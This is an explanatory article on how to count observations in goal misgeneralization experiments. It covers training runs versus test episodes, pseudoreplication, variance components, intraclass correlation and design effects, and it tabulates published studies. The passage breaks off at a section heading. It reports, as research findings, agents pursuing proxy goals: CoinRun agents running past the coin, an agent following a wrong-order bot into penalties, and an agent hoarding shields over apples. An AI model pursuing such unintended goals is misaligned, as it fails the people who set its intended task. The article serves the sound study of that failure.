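# Training runs as the unit of analysis in goal misgeneralization experiments

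## Goal misgeneralization experiments and what counts as one observation

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen even when the designers rewarded the right behaviour throughout training. If the intended goal and some other goal, the proxy, earn about the same reward in the training situations, training does little to separate systems that pursue one from systems that pursue the other. The difference appears only when conditions change and the two goals call for different behaviour.

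The standard experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more of them. Researchers train agents in situations where two goals lead to the same behaviour, test them where the goals lead to different behaviour, and record which goal the behaviour serves. A single trained agent can play thousands of test games. Whether those games count as thousands of observations or as one depends on what the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about.

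### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite, in which a program generates a new layout for every level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the game.

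In the training version, the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test version, it sits at a random place that the agent can reach. The trained agent is good at getting to the end of the level, and at test time it mostly runs past the coin to get there.

Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 different levels, and an agent that had learned to get the coin would have earned the same reward on all of them as one that had learned to go right. More levels of the same kind would not have helped to distinguish the two goals, because the levels differed in their obstacles but not in the position of the coin. A test can likewise distinguish goals only if they lead to different behaviour in that test. Moving the coin shows that the agent is not after the coin, but leaves open whether it heads right or heads for the wall. To distinguish these, the team had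 to build another test, with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and the results favoured heading right.

"Pursue a goal" is shorthand here for behaving consistently with that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, and states that the model need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

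### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because it no longer does anything sensible. Researchers call this a capability failure, and it is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization if one looks only at the reward. Shah and colleagues show both in one environment. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it can follow an expert bot that knows the order. When they flip the agent's view upside down at test time, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent shows goal misgeneralization. It skilfully follows the bot around the obstacles and collects one penalty after another, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

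Langosco and colleagues express the distinction in terms of probability. They compare how likely an agent's test-time path is under a goal-seeking policy, averaged over many possible goals, with how likely it is under a policy that merely reacts to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the path is, on average, more likely under the goal-seeking policy. In a small gridworld, where they could compute both likelihoods, they found a 0.9999 probability that a path to the wrong location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. They concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so experimenters count outcomes instead.

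Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the test situation, and they drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. In one of their cases, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables. Given an expression with no unknowns, the model still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a more recent definition with the same core, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal on inputs from outside the training distribution.

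### Arms, runs, levels and episodes

Langosco and colleagues tested whether CoinRun agents go for the coin when it is placed at random in a small share of the training levels. An experiment on this change has two arms, or training conditions. In one, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and in the other it is sometimes elsewhere.

Each arm consists of one or more training runs. A run is one complete execution of the training procedure, and it yields one agent. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Two runs in the same arm with different seeds use the same training setup but produce different networks.

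Each agent then plays a set of levels, where a level is one generated layout. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a margin that the experimenter sets. In their version of a maze game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing. Levels with the cheese elsewhere are usually distinguishing, but not always, since the shortest way to the corner may pass over the cheese. The training distribution contains few or no distinguishing levels, while the test distribution consists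 mostly of them.

An episode is one attempt by one agent at one level. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, two episodes on the same level can end differently. An experimenter can give every agent in both arms the same set of levels, and then a level with an awkward jump affects all of them.

These layers require very different amounts of compute. A CoinRun run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one GPU. Brown and Young, whose mazes are much smaller, train for 3 million steps per stage and stop each test episode after 200 steps, so one stage of training uses as many steps as 15,000 full-length test episodes. Researchers with a fixed compute budget will be tempted to add episodes instead of runs.

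### Scoring an agent

The proxy score is the share of one agent's test episodes in which it pursues the proxy goal. In CoinRun, two things distort the obvious measure, which is the number of episodes in which the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes pick it up anyway, because a randomly placed coin can lie on its route. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible and recording how often the agent would have touched it. Some agents are killed by an enemy or get stuck, and reach neither the coin nor the end of the level. These episodes give little evidence about the agent's goal, and the team counted them separately as capability failures, which they measured on the training levels.

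Suppose an agent plays 200 test episodes. In 120 it reaches the end without the coin, in 50 it touches the coin, and in 30 it dies or gets stuck. The raw score is 60%, but leaving out the 30 failed episodes raises it to 120 out of 170, or 71%. Suppose also that an agent blind to the coin would touch it in a quarter of the levels it completes. If an agent pursues the proxy in a share *q* of its completed episodes and always gets the coin in the others, it will miss the coin in *q* × (1 − 0.25) of its completed episodes. Setting that equal to 71% gives *q* = 94%. The same agent can therefore look divided between two goals or almost entirely committed to the proxy, depending on whether the score excludes failed episodes and corrects for accidental coin contact. Excluding failed episodes may also bias the estimate, because an agent that runs the whole level meets more enemies than one that stops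 at a coin halfway, so the excluded episodes may contain more than their share of proxy pursuit.

Researchers can also design the test to remove the ambiguity. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They calculated how often it chose the gem, excluding cases in which it could reach the gem only by going through the red line. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked the agents' skill by measuring return, which is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Agents that earned a high return on ordinary levels, and a high return as measured by the proxy on distinguishing levels, had evidently not forgotten how to navigate. Brown and Young place two objects in a maze and record how often the agent reaches the first object, the second object, or neither within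 200 steps.

An experimenter can turn the proxy score into a yes-or-no verdict by counting an agent as having adopted the proxy if its score exceeds some threshold, say 80%. The proxy-adoption rate of an arm is then the share of its runs whose agents exceed the threshold. The experimenter has to fix the threshold before seeing the scores, because with a few agents in each arm, a threshold chosen afterwards can often make two arms look different or alike. The verdict also discards information. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone, at the expense of the apples that earned reward. It collected more shields than it should have but fewer than an agent that always put shields first, so its score is meaningful but neither yes nor no describes it well.

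### A claim about an agent and a claim about a method

Episodes are the right evidence for the claim that one trained agent pursues the proxy, and more episodes make that evidence stronger. The claim that a training method produces agents that pursue the proxy is about all the agents the method would yield, nearly all of which nobody has trained.

A training method may produce different agents on different runs, so a finding about one agent may not hold for the method in general. Shah and colleagues explain that misgeneralization becomes possible when several settings of a network's parameters do equally well in training but differ at test time. Which setting training arrives at depends partly on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, which are part of the method, and partly on chance, such as the initial weights, which can vary from run to run.

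A test of an intervention has to support a claim about the training method. Randomizing some of the coins changes training, so measuring its effect requires comparing agents trained that way with agents trained without it. With one agent in each arm, any difference between the two mixes the effect of the intervention with the luck of two seeds. Running ten thousand more episodes would measure that mixture more precisely without separating its parts. Using the same seed in both arms doesn't solve the problem, because a seed that is lucky for one training recipe may not be lucky for the other. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that a method can win merely because its seed gave a good initialization or a good order of training batches, and that fixing one seed for all runs does not prevent this. It recommends training several systems with different seeds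 and reporting the range.

(A single agent can settle some questions. If one agent runs past the coin, then goal misgeneralization can happen, though people dispute how much further an experiment without repeated runs can go.)

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount it would vary across many repetitions of the experiment. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of such repetitions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention has no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

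A standard error describes how much a result would vary if the experiment were repeated, so it depends on which part of the experiment is repeated. Suppose an agent pursues the proxy in 900 of 1,000 episodes, each on a fresh level. If repeating the experiment means running the same agent on another 1,000 levels, the standard error is about one percentage point. If it means training a new agent from a different seed, the 1,000 episodes can't provide a standard error, because they all come from one training run. The next agent might pursue the proxy in 90% of episodes or in 10%.

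### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists encountered and named this problem decades earlier. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment is not replicated, even if there are many samples, or when the replicates are not statistically independent. Of the field experiments he surveyed that tested for treatment effects, 48% had made this mistake.

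LibreTexts' *Pseudoreplication*, a page from an open statistics textbook, describes a trial in which two groups of 100 patients take different blood pressure drugs and a researcher measures every patient on ten successive days. That gives 1,000 readings per group, which makes significant differences easy to find. But ten readings from one patient will be much alike. A patient with inherited low blood pressure is counted ten times, so a group that happens to include a few such patients will look as if its drug worked. In a CoinRun experiment, the training condition corresponds to the drug, the run to the patient and the episode to the reading, and there may be fewer runs per condition than the trial's 100 patients per group.

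Hurlbert illustrates how false positives increase with the number of readings by imagining a field of beetles and a herbicide that has no effect on them. An experimenter splits the field in half, sprays one half, and counts beetles in sample plots on both sides. The halves look identical, but one has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. With 3 samples from each half, a standard test wrongly finds an effect of the herbicide 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The figure rises to 16% with 30 samples, 42% with 100, and 88% with 300. The test's arithmetic is correct, but the experimenter attributes a real difference between the two halves to the herbicide. If the experimenter instead assigns many small plots at random to spraying or no spraying, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Hurlbert offers this as a way to tell true replication from false.

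Two agents trained with the same recipe will get somewhat different scores, and with enough evaluation episodes that difference becomes statistically significant. An experimenter who applied an intervention with no effect to one of them would then report that it worked or that it backfired.

Most experimenters train more than one agent per arm, but they can still make a subtler form of the mistake, which Hurlbert calls sacrificial pseudoreplication. The analyst pools the replicates' samples and loses the information on how much the replicates vary. For example, three agents per arm with 1,000 episodes each are analyzed as 3,000 episodes per arm. Hurlbert also rejects the common practice of pooling replicates when a test finds no significant difference between them. Two plots in a field are never identical, and the test may have missed the difference because it had too few samples.

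He advises computing one mean for each independent unit and running the test on those means. Extra samples make each mean more precise but do not add units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, defines the unit as the level at which the experiment draws its conditions afresh and independently. By that rule, a million data packets from one simulated network with one seed are one unit observed a million times. For a claim about a training method, the unit is the seed, so the three agents with their 3,000 episodes provide three independent values. How badly the pooled analysis misleads depends on how far apart those values tend to be. In Hurlbert's field, a gap of 2 beetles in 50 was enough to make it misleading.

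## Statistical theory: how variation divides among runs, levels and episodes

Hurlbert's advice to compute one mean per independent unit works even if nobody knows how much the units differ. But an experimenter choosing between more runs, more levels and more episodes needs to know how much each contributes to the variation in outcomes. Psychometricians developed generalizability theory to divide the variation in test scores and ratings among its sources. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied it to reinforcement learning agents, with training seeds, maps and repeated evaluations as the sources.

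### The parts of one outcome

Give an episode the value 1 if the agent pursues the proxy and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that every agent in an arm plays every level several times. The model writes each outcome as a sum:

outcome = mean + run effect + level effect + run-by-level effect + episode noise

The mean is the arm's true average over all the runs the training method could yield and all the levels the generator could produce. The run effect is the difference between one agent's own average and that mean, so an agent that has adopted the proxy has a large positive run effect if most others have not. The level effect is the same for every agent. In CoinRun, for example, a coin far from the natural route raises the proxy outcome for all of them. The run-by-level effect is what remains, after the run and level effects, when an agent does unusually well or badly on a particular level,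 for instance because it never learned a certain jump. Episode noise is the difference between two attempts by the same agent at the same level.

The model treats runs and levels as random draws and assumes that the effects are independent of each other and average zero. The variance of each effect is therefore its average squared size. The four variances are V(run), V(level), V(run × level) and V(episode).

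### The variance of an arm's average

An arm has R runs, L levels and E episodes for each combination of run and level, which makes RLE episodes in all. An agent's run effect is present in every one of its LE episodes, so averaging over those episodes leaves it intact. The arm's average therefore contains the average of only R run effects. By the same reasoning it contains the average of L level effects, RL run-by-level effects and RLE pieces of episode noise. An average of *n* independent quantities with variance V has variance V/*n*, and the variances of independent quantities add up. Hence:

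V(average) = V(run)/R + V(level)/L + V(run × level)/(RL) + V(episode)/(RLE)

The number of episodes E appears only in the episode term, so adding episodes can shrink that term toward zero but leaves the other terms unchanged. Adding levels shrinks every term except V(run)/R, which shrinks only with more runs.

Reveron-Fonseca's experiment gives numbers to put in. He trained a small neural network without memory to pick up a red ball in a 7 × 7 grid, starting from 30 different seeds. He tested all 30 agents on the same 64 maps and replayed each finished agent three times per map with new random choices of action. The outcome was success at the task, not the choice between two goals, but the model is the same. He estimated V(run) at 0.0032, V(level) at 0.0911, V(run × level) at 0.0184 and V(episode) at 0.1313. These values and the formula give the standard error of an arm's average success,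 in percentage points, for four designs:

| Runs | Levels | Episodes per run and level | Total episodes | Standard error, claim about new levels | Standard error, claim about these levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 1 | 320 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 64 | 100 | 32,000 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 640 | 1 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 64 | 1 | 3,200 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

Using 100 times as many episodes reduces the standard error for new levels only from 5.0 to 4.6. Using ten times as many levels reduces it much more, because the levels in this task differed a lot and the runs only a little. The last column omits V(level)/L because a claim about a fixed set of levels has no sampling error from drawing them. Reveron-Fonseca notes that with 64 levels, no number of seeds would narrow the 95% interval for this network's success on new levels to within 5 points either way.

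The ranking of the designs depends entirely on the sizes of the variance components, and these sizes are not a safe guide to goal misgeneralization. V(run) is small when all runs learn the same skill to a similar standard. If instead four runs in five pursue the proxy in 95% of episodes and the fifth does so in 5%, V(run) is about 0.13, forty times Reveron-Fonseca's value.

### Two arms on the same levels

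When both arms play the same levels, the average level effect is part of both averages, and subtracting one average from the other removes it. If the components are the same size in both arms, the difference has variance

2 × [V(run)/R + V(run × level)/(RL) + V(episode)/(RLE)]

Using the same test levels throughout the experiment takes no extra work, and it is a good idea because the difficulty of each level then drops out of comparisons between conditions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reusing the same test questions across conditions for the same reason.

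Level effects cancel only if each level has the same effect in both arms. If training with some randomly placed coins teaches agents to notice coins near their path but not coins high above it, the intervention works on some levels and not on others. The result still holds for the levels in the test, but a claim about new levels must also account for the variation in the intervention's effect between levels, divided by L. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* finds that, in neuroscience experiments where both conditions share the same clusters, ignoring even a little variation of this kind produces too many false positives. Levels are easy to generate, so the simplest protection is to use a great many.

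Giving both arms the same seeds can do something similar for runs, but only to the extent that a seed affects both arms' outcomes in the same way. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between arms by twice the covariance of their outcomes. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports such reductions in an economic simulation with learning agents, where outcomes under the same seed are often positively correlated, and no reduction when they are uncorrelated. Reveron-Fonseca also paired his arms by seed, comparing the network without memory to one with memory. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.2 and 8.7 points across seeds. If the arms had been independent, the gap between them would have had a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is also what his reported interval for the gap implies (20.8 to 29.5 points over 30 seeds). Pairing therefore seems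 not to have reduced the variance. The two networks differed in size, though, and pairing may work better when the networks are identical.

### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Suppose for the moment that levels make no difference, so that each outcome is the mean plus a run effect plus episode noise. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variation that lies between runs:

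ICC = V(run) / [V(run) + V(episode)]

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is also the correlation between two episodes picked at random from the same run. An ICC of 0 means that knowing which agent played doesn't help predict the outcome, and an ICC of 1 means that all episodes from the same run have the same outcome. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with two rats, ten measurements on each, and a population whose true mean is 50. The variance between the rats is 83.3 and the variance within them is 16.6, so the ICC is 0.83. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true mean. Using the two rats' averages gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, which includes the true mean but is very wide because there are only two rats.

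The ICC determines how much the clustering costs. With *m* episodes per run, the average over an arm has variance V(run)/R + V(episode)/(R*m*). If all R*m* episodes were independent, each with the same total variance, the average would have variance [V(run) + V(episode)]/(R*m*). Dividing the true variance by this ideal one gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the design effect. As *m* grows, it approaches an upper limit of R/ICC. With an ICC of 1 it equals the number of runs, and with an ICC of 0.5 it cannot exceed twice that number.

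Because *m* multiplies the ICC, a small ICC can still produce a large design effect. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) estimates an ICC of only 0.032 for the blood sugar of diabetes patients at the same British general practice. The median practice had 241 such patients, which gives a design effect of 8.7. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomized 38 hospitals, with 22,473 patients, to two ways of managing suspected heart attacks. The share of patients who received the recommended care was 77.3% under one and 75.3% under the other. A test that ignores the hospitals gives a p-value below 0.001, and an analysis with a hospital effect gives 0.56.

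### An example with five runs per arm

Each arm of an experiment has 5 training runs, and the agent from each run plays 200 episodes. An agent that has adopted the proxy pursues it in 95% of episodes, and an agent that hasn't does so in 5%. In the control arm, 4 of the 5 agents have adopted the proxy, compared with 2 of the 5 in the treatment arm.

The control arm's agents pursue the proxy in 4 × 190 + 1 × 10 = 770 of 1,000 episodes, or 77%. The treatment arm's agents do so in 2 × 190 + 3 × 10 = 410 of 1,000, or 41%. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.59 × 0.41 × 2/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points, where 0.59 is the pooled proportion. The 36-point gap is more than 16 times that, which gives a p-value very close to zero. A reader who saw only the pooled percentages would consider the intervention's success settled.

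Now count runs. Six of the ten agents are adopters. If the intervention did nothing, those six could be any six of the ten, and there are 210 ways to choose them. In 50 of these, 4 adopters are in the control arm and 2 in the treatment arm. In another 50 it is the other way round, and in 10 the split is 5 to 1 in one direction or the other. So 110 of the 210 arrangements are at least as lopsided as the one observed, which gives a p-value of 0.52. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. (It is a cautious test, and others make more use of the scores, but none of them gets from 0.52 to anything like the pooled result.)

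The design effect explains the gap between the two analyses. Suppose that the control recipe really does produce adopters in 80% of runs. Then:

- V(run) = 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.1296
- V(episode) = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- ICC = 0.1296 / 0.1771 = 0.73
- design effect = 1 + 199 × 0.73 ≈ 147
- effective sample size = 1,000 / 147 ≈ 7

A thousand episodes from these five agents give about as much information about the recipe as seven independent episodes would. Cutting the test to 20 episodes per agent would lower the effective sample size from 6.8 to 6.7, and raising it to 10,000 per agent would leave it at 6.8. The standard error of the control arm's 77% is 16 points, whereas the pooled calculation gives 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the arms is 25 points, allowing for the larger run variance when only 40% of runs adopt, so the observed gap of 36 points is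 1.4 standard errors from zero.

The pooled test also fails when the intervention has no effect. If both arms have a true adoption rate of 80% and five runs each, they will have different numbers of adopters 68% of the time. A difference of one adopter moves the pooled percentage by 18 points, which is always significant with a thousand episodes per arm. An experimenter who pools would therefore report an effect in about two out of three experiments on a useless intervention.

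Biologists make the equivalent mistake when they treat pregnant animals and count each offspring as an observation. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed a random sample of such studies and found that only 22% replicated the right unit.

### Estimating the components

In the example the rates were known. In practice an experimenter has to estimate the components from the data, and the oldest method uses mean squares from an analysis of variance. For one arm, the mean square between runs is the sample variance of the run averages multiplied by *m*. The mean square within runs is the average variance of the episodes around their own run's average. The mean square between runs contains *m* × V(run) plus one helping of V(episode), since episode noise also makes the run averages differ. Subtracting and dividing gives

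V(run) ≈ (mean square between runs − mean square within runs) / *m*

For the control arm above, the mean square is 32.4 between runs and 0.048 within runs, so V(run) is 0.162 and the ICC is 0.77. The earlier ICC of 0.73 was calculated as if the 80% adoption rate were known. The new estimate is slightly higher because the mean is estimated from the same five runs, so the sample variance divides by 4 instead of 5.

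With shared levels, the experimenter instead subtracts the mean square for the run-by-level effect and divides the difference by LE. Estimating V(run × level) requires at least two episodes per run and level, because with only one, an agent's particular response to a level can't be separated from noise. Reveron-Fonseca used replays for this purpose. The subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate, which he reports as zero.

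Mixed-effects models do the same job more flexibly. They combine fixed effects, which are the quantities of interest, such as the difference between two arms, with random effects, which are treated as draws from a population. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed such models for machine learning experiments, with the random seed as one of the factors. In a goal misgeneralization experiment, the arm would be a fixed effect, and the run and the level would be random effects. The software finds the variances that make the data most likely, and it can handle missing episodes and unequal numbers of levels, which the mean-square formulas handle badly. The psychology workflow gives a short example in R and warns that a model may be too simple if it lets the averages vary between sessions or items but not the effect of the condition.

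With few runs, any method will estimate V(run) imprecisely. If run effects are normally distributed, five runs give a 95% interval for V(run) from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. Even with 30 seeds, Reveron-Fonseca's estimate of 0.0032 had an interval from 0.0012 to 0.0053. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that such estimates can be "hugely imprecise" with fewer than five groups. *Fixed or random?* lists rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups, which are five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and calls the ecologists' threshold arbitrary.

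The problem is worse when run effects take only two values. If the true adoption rate is 80%, there is a 33% chance that all five runs in an arm adopt the proxy. The five scores are then all near 95%, the estimate of V(run) is near zero, the design effect is near 1, and treating a thousand episodes as independent seems justified. With three runs, the chance that all of them agree is 52%. Some experimenters pool the episodes if the estimated ICC is low, a practice Hurlbert rejected. With three agents per arm, they will more often than not pool in exactly the situation where pooling is worst.

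Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied language-model agents that write notes into a store and read them back later. They ran five models on each seed. The seed sets up the agent's run, and no training is involved. They estimated the seed's share of the variance at 2.0% from three seeds and 68.8% from nine. The second estimate gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.688 = 3.75, so five runs on one seed give as much information as 1.33 independent runs. The correlation between one of their model rankings and the predicted order fell from 0.98 with three seeds to between 0.31 and 0.80 with 44.

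### Yes/no outcomes

An outcome that can only be 0 or 1 has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average, so the ICC changes with the adoption rate even if adopters and non-adopters behave just as before. In the example, the ICC is 0.73 when 80% of runs adopt the proxy, 0.80 when 40% do, and 0.45 when 5% do. An intervention that works will change the ICC of its own arm. For this reason, Billot and colleagues recommend estimating the ICC separately in each arm, but add that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few clusters.

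Software can also report the wrong ICC. The usual mixed-effects model for yes/no data is logistic, and it assumes a continuous hidden quantity that produces a 1 when it passes a cut-off. Some packages report the ICC of this hidden quantity, which is V(run) / (V(run) + π²/3), with V(run) on the logistic scale. With the control arm's rates, this ICC is 0.63, while the ICC of the outcomes is 0.73. Martin and colleagues point out that only the ICC of the yes/no outcomes belongs in the design effect.

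The standard mixed-effects model also assumes that run effects are normally distributed, with most runs near the middle. Runs that settle on one goal or the other don't fit this assumption. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent's store of notes tended to end up either mostly right or almost entirely wrong. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended between the two outcomes, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread, and the overall mean was a fair description of 8.2% of the runs. Similarly, agents in the example's control arm score either 95% or 5%, so the arm's 77% average describes none of them. The variance formula still holds for such data because it requires the effects to be independent, not normal. The intervals and p-values that a program computes from a normal model are less reliable.

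Counting adopters avoids the normality assumption but requires a threshold. In the example, 200 episodes measure a 95% score to within about 1.5 points, so no adopter will fall below the 80% threshold by chance. Scores near a threshold, however, can cross it by chance. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having "acquired" the task if it reached at least 75% success on two consecutive checks of 32 episodes each. Replaying the same saved networks with fresh random actions changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs, and he attributes 76% of the variation in the verdict to evaluation noise. More episodes help in this case, because the noise is in the measurement of each run. A sensible rule is to use enough episodes that no run's verdict is in doubt, and to use the rest of the budget for more runs.

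### Variance components in a published machine learning result

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, applied this kind of analysis to a published claim about a technique for fine-tuning (further training) the language model BART to summarize text. The technique was supposed to make the results more stable. The original paper reported the best of 10 seeds. On a collection of news articles, the technique scored 44.38 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.16 on Rouge-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

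Hagmann and colleagues trained the baseline from 18 new seeds and the technique from 5. Comparing the best model of each kind, they confirmed the improvement, with a small effect (p < 0.0001). When they included all 30 combinations of 5 seeds with the 3 regularization strengths and 2 types of noise that the technique's designers had proposed, the result reversed, with the baseline averaging 44.15 and the technique 41.06 (p < 0.0001).

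To find the cause, Hagmann and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to the technique's Rouge-1 scores on individual summaries. Differences between the texts accounted for 55.8% of the variance, the regularization setting for 15.0%, the random seed for 0.7% and the noise type for 0.3%, while 27.1% remained unexplained. On the two other Rouge measures, the seed's share was 0.5% and 0.2%, and the regularization setting's was 8.3% and 28.4%. They call the seed's contribution negligible. They also compute a reliability coefficient, which is a form of ICC with the texts as the classes. They want a high value, because it means that the scores mostly reflect the texts. By contrast, an ICC with runs as the classes measures how much a result depends on which agent was trained.

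The seed accounts for a negligible share of the variation between single summaries, but it can still matter in a comparison of averages, because averaging over thousands of summaries evens out the differences between texts but not the seed effect. With a seed share of 0.7% and 1,000 test summaries, the design effect is about 8. The estimated seed variance of 0.00012 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.1 Rouge points between seeds, five times the originally reported improvement of 0.22 points. However, an estimate from five seeds is unreliable, and the baseline's 18 seeds varied by less than 0.2 points.

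Their significance tests have the same kind of gap. As written, the two models they compare include a random effect for each text but none for each run, so the run effects end up in the residual error as if they were independent across texts. The p-values for the reversed result are therefore probably too small. The reversal rests mainly on a drop of three Rouge points across the grid, most of which they trace to the regularization setting.

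This study is useful for goal misgeneralization mostly for its method, because its estimates of the share of variation due to seeds come from a summarization score on ordinary test data. Estimating the sizes of the components for goal misgeneralization requires agents that face a shift in which two goals lead to different behavior.

### Environment families

Every component so far belongs to a single environment. Agents trained on CoinRun and tested on 10,000 new CoinRun levels support a claim only about CoinRun, however many agents there are. CoinRun, the maze with the mouse and the cheese, and the task of visiting coloured spheres in order are different environment families, each with its own generator, intended goal and proxy. A claim that an intervention reduces goal misgeneralization in general is a claim about families, so families are a further layer above the runs.

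An agent trained in one family cannot usually play in another, so each family needs its own runs. Suppose that an experimenter tests F families, with R runs per arm in each. The intervention's effect in any one family is its average effect over all families plus a deviation peculiar to that family, with variance V(family × arm). The estimate of the average effect then has variance

V(family × arm)/F + 2V(run)/(FR) + smaller terms for levels and episodes

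With one family, adding runs does not reduce the family term. Suppose the effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, and V(run) is 0.13 as in the example. Forty runs in one family, 20 per arm, give a standard error of 23 points for the general claim, and 1,000 runs would only lower it to 20. Spreading the 40 runs over four families, with five per arm in each, gives 15 points. For the narrower claim about a single family, it is better to do all 40 runs in that family, which gives a standard error of 11 points.

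Psychologists had this argument about the pictures and words they show to participants. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use a new and often larger sample of stimuli as well as new people, since the original effect may have come from peculiarities of the original stimuli. Environments are harder to sample than words because there is no list of all possible environments to draw from at random. Researchers also build or choose environments in which agents are likely to learn a proxy, because an experiment in which every agent learns the intended goal has no misgeneralization to study. The formula assumes random draws, so it will make three published families look more informative than they are. With three families, V(family × arm) is also as hard to estimate as V(run) is with three runs.

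Other choices, such as the learning algorithm, the network's architecture and the way of scoring the proxy, are constant across the whole experiment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a distinction about language model evaluations that also applies here. Variation from sampled items, prompt wordings and repetitions shrinks as one collects more of them within a design, but the contribution of a fixed choice, such as the model or the scoring method, shrinks only if one repeats the experiment under other choices. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting how sensitive the result is to the choice. An experimenter with three families can similarly report the effect in each one separately, without claiming to have measured an average over all possible environments.

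## How published goal misgeneralization studies counted runs and episodes

Experiments on goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning range from a single agent tested on 50,000 levels to eight agents per arm tested on 256 levels each. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun and on mazes, Shah and colleagues used CoinRun and several gridworlds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in three kinds of maze. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a way to correct an agent's goal after training. The table lists the number of runs per arm and the amount of testing per agent.

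| Experiment | Difference between arms | Runs per arm | Test of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Share of training levels with a randomly placed coin | "Multiple", no number | Not stated |
| Langosco and colleagues, gem or line | Single arm | One agent described | 102 choices |
| Langosco and colleagues, passable end wall | Single arm | One agent described | 114 arrivals at the wall |
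| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | Range of coin positions in training | 10 | 1,000 episodes |
| Shah and colleagues, monsters and shields | Length of training episodes | 10, of which 8 reported | 100 episodes |
| Shah and colleagues, tree chopping | Single arm | 1 shown | 100 evaluations for each number of trees |
| Armstrong and colleagues, CoinRun | Standard training or two versions of the correction | One agent described | 50,000 levels |
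| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, cheese in the corner | Training method and share of distinguishing levels | 8 | 256 levels |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, cheese on a dish | The same | 3 | 256 levels |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, keys and chests | The same | 5 | 256 levels |

### Many episodes from one agent

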